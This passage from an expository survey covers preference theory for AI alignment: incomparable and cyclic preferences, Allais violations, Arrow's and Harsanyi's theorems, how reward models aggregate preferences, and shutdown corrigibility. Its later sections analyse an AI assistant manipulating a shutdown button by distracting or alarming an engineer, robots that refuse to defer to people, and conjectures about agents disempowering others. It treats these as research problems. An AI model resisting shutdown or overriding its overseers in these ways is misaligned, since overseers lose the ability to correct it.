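where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y under the two functions, t is the average weight on the first function, τ is the weight's standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator plays the role of noise, and it is largest when the two functions pull strongly in opposite directions.

Suppose the two functions have v = 0.99 and v = 0.9999, the weight averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gamble carries a 0.45% risk. The person takes the gamble about 71% of the time. A learner that assumes a single utility function will infer that the gamble is better and that the person chooses wrongly 29% of the time.

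This matters when the AI has to choose whether to defer to a human. In the paper's model, a robot can carry out a plan, drop it, or defer to the human, and it tries to maximise the human's utility. If the robot is certain of that utility and believes the human makes mistakes, it never defers, because deferring only adds a chance of error. If the human may answer "incomparable" and the robot learns both functions, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives.

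The theorem assumes a particular way of choosing, and a robot with no uncertainty about what people want is an extreme case. The reversals that Nielsen and Rigotti observed fit the theory. But the 14% figure comes from pairs that people had said they could rank, so an "incomparable" button wouldn't remove all the apparent noise.

Such a button also makes learning harder. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns from an expert's comparisons, where the expert may call two courses of events incomparable. It shows that with several objectives, no model that meets the paper's requirements has a training loss that is convex in the utility difference. A system that keeps improving its fit reaches the best one if the loss is convex, but otherwise it can get stuck, so the paper's bound on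 the error includes a term that doesn't vanish.

### Options that nobody has conceived of

A person who can't choose between the egg and the album at least knows what both are, but a superintelligent AI might have options that no human could have thought of. Conitzer points out in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that humans can't give examples of such options, and so imagines humans who serve ants.

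In one scenario, the humans may do only things that ants could recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They cannot use antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans may do anything and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. In a third, a council works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand this option would no longer be the same kind of creature.

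In a compatibility theorem, human judgements don't constrain the utility an AI assigns to outcomes people haven't imagined. Suppose we add an outcome called *strange* to the example, and the AI gives it a utility of 5 while keeping the ordinary outcome at v = 0.9995. The AI still agrees with every comparison the person makes and obeys the safety rule. But it would give up the ordinary outcome for a gamble with a 79% chance of catastrophe and a 21% chance of the strange outcome, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.05. Designers could limit the risk it accepts to 0.05% by forbidding it to value any unfamiliar outcome above the great one. The AI would then pass up anything far better than what people already know, and it would still have to choose a utility below the cap for each unfamiliar outcome without human guidance.

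How serious this problem is depends on how far AI outstrips people. If humans could, with enough time and help, learn to understand whatever an AI proposes, new options would leave only ordinary gaps in their preferences, which they could close by thinking about the options. Conitzer considers this possibility but sees no good reason to be confident of it, citing quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century.

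## Transitivity and independence: what if preferences are inconsistent?

If a person can't compare two options, the AI can rank them either way. Inconsistent preferences are a bigger problem because sometimes no utility function can represent them, even without a safety rule.

The simplest inconsistency is a strict cycle. Suppose the engineer prefers repair plan a to plan b, b to c, and c to a. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a). The compatibility condition also rules one out, because the differences a − b, b − c and c − a sum to zero when each has a weight of 1. Both arguments apply to cycles of any length, whether the plans are certain outcomes or lotteries.

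### Do people have cyclic preferences?

In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cyclic preferences using five gambles. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize shrank. Tversky suspected that people ignore small differences in probability. Someone who does this compares neighbouring gambles by their prizes, and so prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on. But the chances of winning the first and last gambles differ by 17 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so the same person prefers the last to the first.

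Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and the eight whose answers fitted this pattern then compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times each. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, five of the eight had statistically significant cycles.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that such majorities can form a cycle even if the person's preferences never do. They imagine an academic who always picks the nearer of two meeting places. On Mondays the alumni centre is nearest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over a term, the academic chooses the centre over the library, the library over the coffee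 shop, and the coffee shop over the centre, each two-thirds of the time. Voting cycles can arise in the same way when voters' rankings differ.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. If a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, then a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c. It follows that

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

The academic's choices just satisfy the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened students compared gambles from three sets, and only one student violated the inequality, on two of the three sets.

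Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reached a different conclusion from some of the same data. They compared several models of choice on data from 116 people in Tversked's experiment and four replications. They found strong support for models with cyclic majorities in 35% of people, and for models that violate the inequality in 23%. In the three experiments that didn't screen participants, they found strong support for models that violate the inequality in 20 of 77 people.

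Part of the disagreement is statistical. Regenwetter and colleagues reject transitivity only if the data clearly contradict it, and 20 choices per pair are often too few to tell. For four of Tversky's eight students, a transitive model and a cyclic one both fit acceptably. Ranyard and colleagues used one set of each person's choices to predict whether another set would show cyclic majorities. They found cyclic majorities in 20 of the 29 people for whom they predicted them, but in only 5 of the 31 others. This suggests that the majorities aren't just random errors, although an academic whose preferences changed on a fixed timetable would be equally predictable.

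Response times provide another way to separate cycles from noise. People answer easy questions faster and make fewer mistakes on them, so mistakes tend to be slow. Using this observation, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y, and more often for at least one limit.

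One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials. The same person chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify this as a true cycle. Another participant's cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, failed the test on the last comparison and could be noise. The inequality gives the same classification, with totals of 1.15 for the first cycle and 0.95 for the second.

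Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 people. It could establish every preference in only 21% of possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of those cycles, an average of 19% in the first and 14% in the second were real. The second experiment is also one of the five that Ranyard and colleagues analysed, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

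The choice of options matters a lot too. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern. In one set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes, depending on the draw. The first pays £15, £15 or £3, the second always pays £10, and the third pays £27, £5 or £5. In two draws out of three, the first pays more than the second, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Yet when 220 students compared the same amounts in dollars, along with three similar sets, only about 3% of their preference patterns were cyclic after correction for errors.

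The evidence therefore suggests that a minority of people have truly cyclic preferences, mostly among options that researchers designed to produce cycles. A designer who finds a cycle in one round of answers should repeat the questions before treating the cycle as a preference.

### Ranking utility and expected utility

Complete and transitive preferences over finitely many outcomes guarantee a *ranking utility*, a function that puts the outcomes in order of preference. The common claim that they guarantee a utility function, without qualification, is a simplification. To build a ranking utility, we can give each outcome a score equal to the number of outcomes, including itself, that it is at least as good as. In the grid case, the new software gets 3, the old software 2 and a blackout 1.

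But the numbers 300, 2 and 1 would give the same order, so averages on either scale mean nothing. A half-and-half gamble between the new software and a blackout averages 2 on the first scale, the same as the old software, but 150.5 on the second, far above the old software's 2. The ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which scale describes the engineer's attitude to gambles.

For expected utility to represent the engineer's preferences over lotteries, those preferences must also satisfy continuity and independence. Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee that any utility function can rank the lotteries, because there are infinitely many of them. The engineer who considers the new software only to break ties has complete and transitive preferences, but we can't reproduce them by assigning each lottery a single number. If continuity holds but independence fails, we can assign such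 numbers, but they aren't averages of the outcomes' utilities.

### The Allais choices

The best-known violations of independence come from the economist Maurice Allais, who published his examples in 1953. In a common dollar version, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
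| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The typical answers are A and D. Many people would rather have a certain million than run a 1% risk of getting nothing, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they choose the larger prize.

With the outcomes in the table's order, A − B and C − D both equal (−0.10, 0.11, −0.01), so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. People typically prefer A to B but D to C, which puts A − B and D − C on the list of demands. These two vectors sum to zero with equal weights, so the list fails the compatibility condition.

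These answers don't involve a cycle, and a ranking utility can reproduce them. Suppose the prizes have utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, and each lottery's score is its expected utility minus 0.2·z·(1 − z), where z is the chance of getting nothing. Then A scores higher than B (0.900 to 0.899), and D scores higher than C (0.082 to 0.079). Ranking all lotteries by this score gives complete, transitive and continuous preferences, but no utility function has an expected value that ranks the lotteries the same way.

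The pattern matters for safety because the person treats the first 1% of risk as special. If the "nothing" outcome were a blackout, they would refuse to raise its probability from zero to 1% but would accept an increase from 89% to 90% for the same possible gain. Many people would consider that sensible caution, but an AI with a single utility function can't reproduce it.

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of the Allais questions, 82% of 72 people chose the certain prize in the first question, and 83% chose the larger, slightly less likely prize in the second. A 2020 replication put the 1979 paper's questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), people gave the same answers as in the 1970s to nearly every question. But the Allais pattern depends on the experiment's design, and is more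 common when the prizes are large and hypothetical.

Noise also complicates a related pair of choices. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, which brings the expected utilities closer together and makes errors more likely. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that this biases the usual test. When they asked people to value the gambles instead, they found no systematic effect. But valuations can also be biased, and a stricter test of paired choices, applied to existing data in 2026, showed that the effect is still very common.

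### Repairing inconsistent preferences

A designer can point out the conflict and ask the person to resolve it. In a 2022 experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants said whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules, including transitivity and independence. They then chose between lotteries and saw where their choices broke rules they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Participants endorsed the standard rules 85% of the time, compared with 10% for control rules that stated the opposite.

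Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. Participants were more likely to revise choices that broke transitivity than choices that broke the control rule, but there was no robust difference for independence. Their replication, with 451 people, tested a different rule, so the result for transitivity comes only from the original data. The researchers suggest that people may fail to notice violations of independence because the lotteries are complicated, but they also cite experiments in which people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it. A designer therefore has some reason to treat a cycle as a mistake, but much less reason to "correct" someone who gives the Allais answers.

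If the person won't or can't resolve the conflict, the designer can fit the nearest consistent preferences, for example with a linear program that finds the utilities that violate the judgements by the smallest total amount. The program can also treat the safety demands as fixed, so that only the human's judgements can be violated. The AI must then overrule at least one judgement. In the Allais case, with utilities of 1 for $5 million and 0 for nothing, the AI chooses A and C if $1 million has a utility above 10/11, and B and D if it is below. A designer who worries most about the first 1% of risk will pick the higher utility, but the AI will then be more cautious than the person about the second pair.

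"Nearest" also needs a definition, and the number of cycles is a poor measure of distance. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with options numbered 0 to 101, where a person always prefers the higher number, except that 0 beats 101. This reversal creates 100 cycles of three options. If 0 beats 2 instead of 101, there is only one cycle. In both cases, changing one judgement makes the preferences consistent.

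Under the deference principle, the designer doesn't have to choose which judgement to overrule. But the principle does not determine the order of the options in a simple three-way cycle, so the designer has to get that order from somewhere else. The principle is useless for a person with the Allais score above. The person's preferences are complete and transitive, so the AI must be indifferent wherever the person is. But the score's ties lie along curves in the space of lotteries, while expected utility's ties lie along straight lines. An AI with a utility function can be indifferent all along such a curve only if it is indifferent between all lotteries.

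Finally, the designer can give up the utility function. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe models that replace it with a function v(x, y) of two options, which is positive when x is preferred to y and always equals −v(y, x). Such a function can represent any cycle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system that serves as a limited tool can have locally coherent preferences that don't fit any overall utility function.

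This makes compatibility easy to achieve but nearly useless. A two-option function can satisfy any list of strict judgements unless two of them directly contradict each other. In the earlier conflict, an AI using such a function could accept the human's gamble with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, yet obey the rule against the same gamble when the chance is only 0.0001.

A cycle also leaves the AI without a best option. Suppose each of the three repair plans beats the next by the same amount. The AI could pick each plan with probability one third, which is the only mixture that no plan beats on average, but then a random draw would decide which plan the region gets.

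The Allais score gives the AI a best option among any finite set of lotteries, but it can make the AI abandon its own plans. Suppose there is an 11% chance that the AI will get to choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and otherwise it gets nothing. Before the draw, planning to take the million and planning to gamble amount to lotteries C and D, so the AI plans to gamble. If it then gets the choice, the certain million scores 0.900 and the gamble 0.893, so it takes the million, even if someone had approved its plan to gamble.

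### Cycles in training comparisons

Systems that learn from human comparisons usually fit the nearest consistent preferences automatically. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to an exponential of its expected utility. For two options, this gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)])),

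where u is expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The formula allows for mistakes but not for cycles. The logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y is β times the utility difference, so these logarithms must sum to zero around any cycle. For the participant who compared the $400, $425 and $450 gambles, they sum to about 3.2.

If we fit the formula to this participant's choices by maximum likelihood, with equal numbers of trials for each pair, the $425 gamble ranks first, the $400 gamble second and the $450 gamble last. The model predicts that the participant will choose $425 over $400 in 57% of trials, but the participant chose $400 in 65%. It also predicts that the participant will choose $400 over $450 in 62% of trials, but the participant chose $450 in 60%. Reversing one majority would have been enough to break the cycle, but the model reverses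 two. More data in the same proportions would give the same fit.

The options in a language model's preference data are usually different answers to the same prompt. If people compare only two answers to each prompt, no cycle among the answers can appear, however inconsistent those people are. To look for cycles, developers would need to have the same person compare every pair among at least three answers, and do so more than once. A cycle in one round of comparisons could be noise, and a cycle in comparisons pooled from several people could come from disagreement between people whose own preferences are consistent.

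## Whose preferences? Agreement with many people at once

Most AI systems serve many people, who can disagree even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three engineers rank three repair plans. Ann's order is a, b, c, Bob's is b, c, a, and Carol's is c, a, b. Ann and Carol prefer a to b, Ann and Bob prefer b to c, and Bob and Carol prefer c to a. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox of voting in 1785.

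Because of the cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the engineers vote on a against b and then put the winner up against c, plan c wins. If they start with b against c, plan a wins, and if they start with a against c, plan b wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that no procedure for combining rankings can meet together when there are more than two options:

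- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure works for every combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

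Majority voting does not always give an ordering. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option below it on each person's list, fails independence.

The theorem assumes that the procedure receives only people's rankings, not how strongly anyone feels. Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from Pearce to show what rankings leave out. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Independence forces the procedure to treat this like any other vote of four to one. That is a bad property for a system meant to avoid catastrophes, because a catastrophe may harm only a minority.

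### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result by considering preferences over lotteries. Suppose that n people rank lotteries by expected utility, with utility functions u₁ to uₙ, and that the AI does the same with u₀. Suppose also that the AI respects unanimity, so that it considers p at least as good as q whenever everyone else does. Then there are weights a₁ to aₙ, none of them negative, and a constant b such that

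u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The proof can use the differences d = p − q from the compatibility condition. Unanimity means that u₀·d is at least zero whenever every uᵢ·d is. By Farkas's lemma, a relative of Gordan's theorem, a linear inequality that follows from a list of others must be a weighted sum of them. The constant b appears because the entries of d always sum to zero, so adding the same number to every outcome's utility doesn't change u·d.

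*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example with fruit to explain why benefits to different people add up. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, which they dislike. In another, the toss decides which of them gets a fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, so unanimity makes the gambles equally good. The benefit of pleasing both must therefore equal the benefit of pleasing only Ann plus the benefit of pleasing only Bob.

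Critics object to this step. Someone who cares about equality may prefer that Ann and Bob share the same fate, and so accept unanimity about outcomes that are certain but reject it about gambles. Peter Diamond objected to independence instead. If a company can restore power to only one of two towns, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes.

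The signs of the weights depend on which unanimity condition we impose. Mongin (1994) gives the theorem in its original form, which requires only that the AI be indifferent when everyone is. This allows negative weights, so even an AI that wants the opposite of what everyone wants meets the condition. The version above rules out negative weights but still allows every weight to be zero, which makes the AI indifferent between all options. To give everyone a positive weight, we must also require the AI to strictly prefer p whenever nobody objects to p and at least one person strictly prefers it.

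### What the weights mean for safety

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a safety demand is compatible with unanimity exactly when some permitted weights produce a utility function that meets it. If there is only one demand, u·d > 0, at least one person's utility function must meet it, because a weighted sum of zero or negative numbers can't be positive.

When there are several safety demands, a combination of people's preferences can meet all of them even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose a rule forbids accepting a 0.1% risk of either a blackout or a chemical leak in exchange for moving from an ordinary outcome to a great one. Preferences satisfy this rule only if each disaster is more than 999 times as bad as the gain is good. For Ann, a blackout is 3,000 times as bad and a leak 500 times, and the reverse is true for Bob. Ann would therefore accept the risk of a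 leak, and Bob the risk of a blackout. If their preferences are combined with equal weights, each disaster is 1,750 times as bad as the gain is good, so the combination satisfies the rule.

If nobody's preferences meet a safety rule's requirement, an AI that follows the rule has to overrule a unanimous judgement. In the three-outcome example, two people with v = 0.998 and v = 0.99 would both accept a 0.15% risk of catastrophe, but a rule requiring v above 0.999 forbids it. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) gives a way to measure such departures. If the AI's utility for p is never more than ε below its utility for q when everyone considers p at least as good as q, then its utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of people's utilities. In the example, an ε just above 0.001 is enough for the AI to follow the rule, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and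 great is 1.

Now suppose that a cautious user has v = 0.9995 and a bold user has v = 0.99. If the cautious user has a share w of the weight, the AI's value is

v = 0.9995w + 0.99(1 − w).

For v to exceed 0.999, w must be greater than 0.009/0.0095, or about 94.7%. Equal weights give v = 0.99475, so the AI would accept risks of up to 0.525%, more than five times what the rule allows. If all users count equally, cautious users must outnumber bold ones by more than 18 to 1.

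### A fair result or a veto in disguise?

At a risk of 0.1%, which the rule forbids, the cautious user loses 0.0005 from the gamble and the bold user gains 0.009, 18 times as much. An AI that obeys the rule must still side with the cautious user. This resembles a veto, but a true veto would hold however large the bold user's stake was, whereas here the bold user could still prevail in other decisions where their stake was more than about 18 times the cautious user's. Allan Gibbard found true vetoes when he relaxed Arrow's conditions by no longer requiring the group's indifference to be transitive. The remaining procedures are all oligarchies, in which any member can block a group preference they oppose.

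But the figure of 18 depends on how we compare the two users. We could set the gain from ordinary to great at 1 for both, instead of setting each user's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. A fall from ordinary to catastrophe is then a loss of 1,999 for the cautious user and 99 for the bold one. With equal weights, the combined loss is 1,049, which is above the required 999, and the cautious user needs only 47.4% of the weight. Neither user's choices have changed. Under the uniqueness clause, we can rescale each person's utilities separately, so we can't tell from any set of choices between gambles whose stake is larger.

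Peitler and Schlag defend the 0-to-1 scale. They require the group's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respect unanimity, treat people alike and stay the same when some options become unavailable. They also weaken Arrow's independence condition. The group may ignore preferences about an unavailable option only if each person has an equally good lottery among the remaining options. When n people face at least 2n + 4 possible options, only one rule survives, which is to add up everyone's utilities on the 0-to-1 scale. (The example here has too few outcomes for the theorem, so it only illustrates the rule.)

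This rule's result depends on which outcomes are listed as possible. Suppose we add a chemical leak to the list. For the bold user, a leak is 20 times as far below great as a blackout is, while the cautious user considers the two equally bad. Rescaling then divides the bold user's stake in blackouts by 20, which leaves the cautious user with about 95.2% of the influence on that issue. The AI now obeys the rule about blackouts, though neither user has changed their mind about them.

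Equal treatment therefore can't settle the matter until someone chooses a scale. Whatever the scale, giving the cautious user 95% of the weight just to satisfy the rule is a poor solution, because that weight also applies to every other decision, including those with no risk of catastrophe. If the case for the rule is that a blackout would hurt people who aren't users, it makes more sense to count those people too, or to impose the rule separately and accept that a single utility function may not represent it.

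Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose an update is certain to cut off power to either the north or the south and bring cheap electricity to the other. If each region's manager is confident that the other region will lose power, both will approve the update, although one of them must be wrong. Peitler and Schlag cite Mongin's later proof that when beliefs differ, a group preference can't in general both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility. The problem remains even if preferences can be incomplete, and *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds it more severe than expected. A sensible response is to respect unanimity only about gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts.

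### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley starts from conflicts between moral principles, which can arise within one person. The argument uses impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest is by Gustaf Arrhenius and has four principles, illustrated here with welfare levels from 1 (barely worth living) to 101:

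1. Some population in which everyone has welfare 100 is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has welfare 3.
2. Raising those people to 101 and adding any number of people at 1 doesn't make things worse.
3. If the number added is large enough, a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 is at least as good, because it is equal.
4. The same number of people with everyone at 3 is better still.

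Principles 2 to 4 imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original one at 100, which contradicts principle 1. So any complete and transitive ranking violates at least one principle. Eckersley argues that this affects real systems, such as those that allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests, because they implicitly weigh length of life, quality of life and fertility. Learning from human feedback wouldn't help if the result were still a complete ranking.

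One of Eckersley's alternatives is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the four comparisons must remain undecided, because any three of them determine the fourth by transitivity. Another alternative assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of n principles, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one principle is therefore violated with a probability of 1/n or more, which is 25% for the four principles above.

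An objection is that one of the principles may be false. Huemer, for example, defends the view that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley replies that building one answer into a powerful system would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. This reply is a reason for caution about population ethics, but it does not show that a system with a narrower task, such as advising on grid software, needs a partial ordering.

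Deciding how to act is harder. Eckersley concedes that when options are unranked, doing nothing, asking a supervisor, choosing at random and searching for a better option all have drawbacks. A hospital with one free bed and two patients can't leave the choice open for long. With probabilities, the system could take the action most likely to be best if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. But that rule ignores the stakes, so it could choose an action with a 90% chance of being slightly better and a 10% chance of being disastrous. If the system instead accounts for the stakes by averaging utilities across the rankings, it again has a single utility function, with moral theories in place of Harsanyi's people.

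Eckersley's main safety argument is a conjecture that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and contain no uncertainty will almost always try to disempower others. Eckersley also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley offers no proof of either conjecture.

An AI that serves a group also has to combine its members' partial orderings. Some existing rules produce a group preference that ranks options none of the members can compare. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a unanimity condition that prevents this when all members have the same set of utility functions. If those functions also don't conflict about some pair of options, the group must have the same set too.

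### How reward models combine preferences

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. When people disagree, this amounts to a voting procedure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this procedure. The usual training method fits the Boltzmann formula for two options, called the Bradley–Terry model, to people's choices. With unlimited data, and if each answer could receive any score, the reward model would rank answers by Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other training objectives correspond to other voting rules, so developers could choose the rule deliberately.

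Because the Borda count fails independence, adding a near-duplicate answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of people prefer the answer "wait" to the answer "replace the software", and we then add a clumsy paraphrase of "replace" that everyone ranks just below the original. "Wait" beats each alternative 60% of the time. "Replace" beats "wait" 40% of the time and its paraphrase every time, for an average of 70%, so it now comes first. Giving less weight to near-duplicates fixes this, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

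Comparisons also hide how much people care. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, they report that in the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds that of the Borda winner by a factor that grows at least in proportion to how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. The loss grows with reliability because someone who always picks the answer they prefer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

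A reward model can even violate unanimity, the premise of Harsanyi's theorem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. If we label the features helpfulness and safety, the only voter cares mostly about safety. The voter compares three answers with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ), where δ is tiny. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in helpfulness, so training puts nearly all the weight on helpfulness. The model then ranks (0, 0) above (−δ, δ), although the voter prefers (−δ, δ). With several voters, disagreement can have the same effect as the limit on the weights.

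More flexible models don't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy construct counterexamples for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width, though these don't establish how common such failures are. They also show that linear rewards do satisfy unanimity when the comparisons have equal lengths and cover all directions evenly, provided that at least two voters differ. Developers normally collect much less orderly data than this.

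Cycles are another obstacle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences exactly when they contain no cycle. They also show that with at least three people, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The second result assumes that people's rankings are random and follow one of a family of distributions, which includes the case where all rankings are equally likely. Real people often agree that some answers are terrible, so cycles may be confined to the better ones.

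*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, without forcing cyclic preferences into a ranking. Liu and colleagues show that, without other constraints, the solution mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others by majority. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the smallest possible worst-case loss under the Bradley–Terry assumptions above. But the mix can still include an unsafe answer, such as a repair plan with a risk that the company forbids.

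Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how different types of preference are distributed in the population, if utilities are linear in known features and some further conditions hold. Developers could then choose how to combine the preferences, for example by giving priority to the people who would lose most.

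## Accepting shutdown as the safety constraint

An AI may still do something nobody wants, no matter how carefully its developers combine people's preferences, and its operators then need to switch it off. Accepting shutdown is the safety constraint researchers have studied most closely. It is much easier to define than avoiding catastrophe, but it conflicts with almost any goal because an AI can usually achieve more while it is running.

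Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed five requirements for an AI with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

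It is difficult to decide how much utility to assign to a shutdown. Suppose the grid assistant gets utility 1 if nobody presses the button and c if someone does. The chance of a press is 10%, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1c. The assistant could instead distract the engineer, which rules out a press but lowers the value of continuing to 0.99. This is better than leaving the button alone if c is below 0.9. The assistant could also alarm the engineer, which raises the chance of a press to 90% and again lowers the value of continuing to 0.99. That is worth 0.099 + 0.9c, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is above about 1.001.

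Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When an AI loses some utility by manipulating the button, a low enough c makes it prevent a press and a high enough c makes it cause one. If manipulation loses no utility, only c = 1 works in the example, and the right value changes whenever the assistant finds a better plan.

A method called *utility indifference* keeps adjusting c to match the value of continuing. But an indifferent assistant has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Nayebi adds in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that the method doesn't ensure that the assistant is honest or that any AIs it builds are obedient.

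### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another reason for an AI to accept shutdown. As in the earlier model of deference, a robot that is uncertain of a human's utility can carry out a plan, drop it or let the human decide. Here, carrying out the plan means bypassing the off switch, and dropping it means the robot switches itself off, which has utility 0.

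Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the engineer and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 2. If the robot waits, an engineer who knows the plan's value will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the plan's utility,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

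The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the robot's better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

This changes if the human sometimes chooses the worse option, a case covered in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). If the engineer does this with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, while acting without waiting is worth 2. Waiting is therefore worse when e exceeds 40%, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong about the plan. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it would. For example, a robot that is 99% sure of its plan would overrule an engineer who errs 2% of the time.

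*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses a more realistic model, where people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. In 1,000 simulated games, the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A version that kept only its best estimate, and so had no uncertainty, never deferred. If asking uses resources, such as the engineer's time, a robot with no uncertainty avoids supervision even by a human who never makes mistakes.

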